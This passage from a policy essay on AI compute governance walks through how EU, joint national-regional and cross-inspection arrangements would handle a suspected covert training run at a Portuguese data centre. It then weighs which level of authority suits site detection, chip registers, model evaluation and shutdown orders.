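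The AI Act's split would be slowest, because the AI Office would have to write to the developer and wait for an answer. The developer might reply that the model is still in research and therefore outside the Act. If the developer already sold its own chatbot in Europe, the AI Office could inspect its European premises over the chatbot, but would need a real link between that inspection and the new training run. The data centre belongs to another company, which might refuse to admit inspectors on those grounds. By then the 15 days would probably be over. The Commission could still keep the finished model off the EU market, but the developer could use it elsewhere.

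A joint team would already know the site. Its Portuguese members could call the grid operator, read the rental contract and prepare the application to a local judge on the same day. The judge would probably apply the limits that the Court of Justice set in competition cases, and the employee's report would supply the grounds for suspicion. However, a Portuguese official might leak the plans to a ministry that had worked hard to attract the data centre. An order to halt the run would also need approval from a higher committee, which could delay it. In banking, the Governing Council's period of ten working days is cut to 48 hours in an emergency, and an AI body would need a similar rule.

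In this example the site is large enough for a joint team. If it had only 1,000 chips, the Portuguese authority might supervise it alone, and the regional body would first have to take over the case.

Under cross-inspection, the secretariat might choose a Swedish verification specialist and a Polish data-centre engineer. They would have no reason to protect a Portuguese employer, but both have other jobs and might need several days to get away. Since the reports pass through the national authority, Portugal would know about the visit from the start. If the company refused, the inspectors would depend on Portuguese law and police, and if the government refused, the dispute would become diplomatic. Argentina and Brazil face at least one further source of pressure. NTI, an American nuclear-security non-profit, notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency would refer a country's non-compliance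 to the United Nations Security Council, but no such body exists for AI.

Whichever design applies, once inside, the inspectors would have to copy the logs, check whether the network settings suit training, interview the staff and perhaps repeat some of the declared work. Baker and colleagues suggest escalating responses to unclear evidence: a request for clarification, a closer investigation, more intrusive checks and finally a temporary shutdown. A request for clarification is polite and takes little effort, but here it would warn the developer. It would be wiser to order the company to preserve its records at the same time, or to ask the question in person on arrival.

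A shutdown would stop the run but would not settle who is right. It would cost about $480,000 a day in lost computing time at $2 per chip-hour, a price Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates. That is affordable for a few days if the suspicion is well founded. But a body that ordered several mistaken shutdowns would soon lose the support of the governments whose police it needs.

### Which tasks suit which level

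National authorities are best placed to look for sites because they have building permits, electricity records and local staff who may notice a warehouse with an unusually large power connection. But a government that wants the investment, or secretly owns the site, has little reason to find it, so the regional body would need the raw electricity data and the right to send its own inspectors to a suspicious address.

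Chips should be listed in a single regional register, so that one office can match each seller's report with the buyer's, as Euratom does with shipments of uranium. A complete list of the chips' locations would be valuable to spies and, in a war, to an enemy's air force. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same danger, so the risk may be tolerable. The risk is still a good reason to keep model weights and other technical secrets out of the register.

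Checks on large training runs and on weight security also belong at regional level, since few people can do them and the same companies operate in several countries. But Europe would be checking only the part of the industry on its territory. If the checks were expensive or slow, developers could train their models elsewhere and send the finished weights to Europe. A regional body can limit this by requiring the same declarations before any model is sold in the EU, but it could not verify declarations about foreign sites without foreign help.

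Either a regional or a global body could evaluate models. A good test is useful everywhere, so a global body would spare developers from repeating it for each region. But governments might wait years for a global body to agree on the tests, and officials from a rival power would have a say in them. A regional body could start earlier and share its results, as long as other regions could repeat a sample of the tests.

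Small data centres and local uses of AI suit national authorities, which can visit them cheaply. Falling computing needs cause the most trouble here, because if a dangerous model soon takes 1,000 chips instead of 10,000, the riskiest sites will move into the group with the weakest supervision. In banking, the European Central Bank can respond to a similar problem by taking over supervision of a smaller bank, but that works only if the national supervisor reports the problem or the central bank notices it.

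It is less clear who should order a shutdown. The regional body has the evidence and can act quickly, but a body that can both accuse a company and stop its work has a lot of power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. In the Portuguese case, a second approval that took a week would use up almost half of the remaining time. As a compromise, the inspectors could order a pause of, say, 72 hours by themselves but need a judge's consent to extend it.

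A global inspectorate would check the regional bodies and draw its own conclusions, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with Euratom. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that the agency works with the consent of states and cannot enforce its findings alone, and predicts that an AI equivalent would face the same limits. The United States and China would have to consent first, because without them a global body would spend much of its time reviewing European inspections while most of the leading models came from elsewhere.
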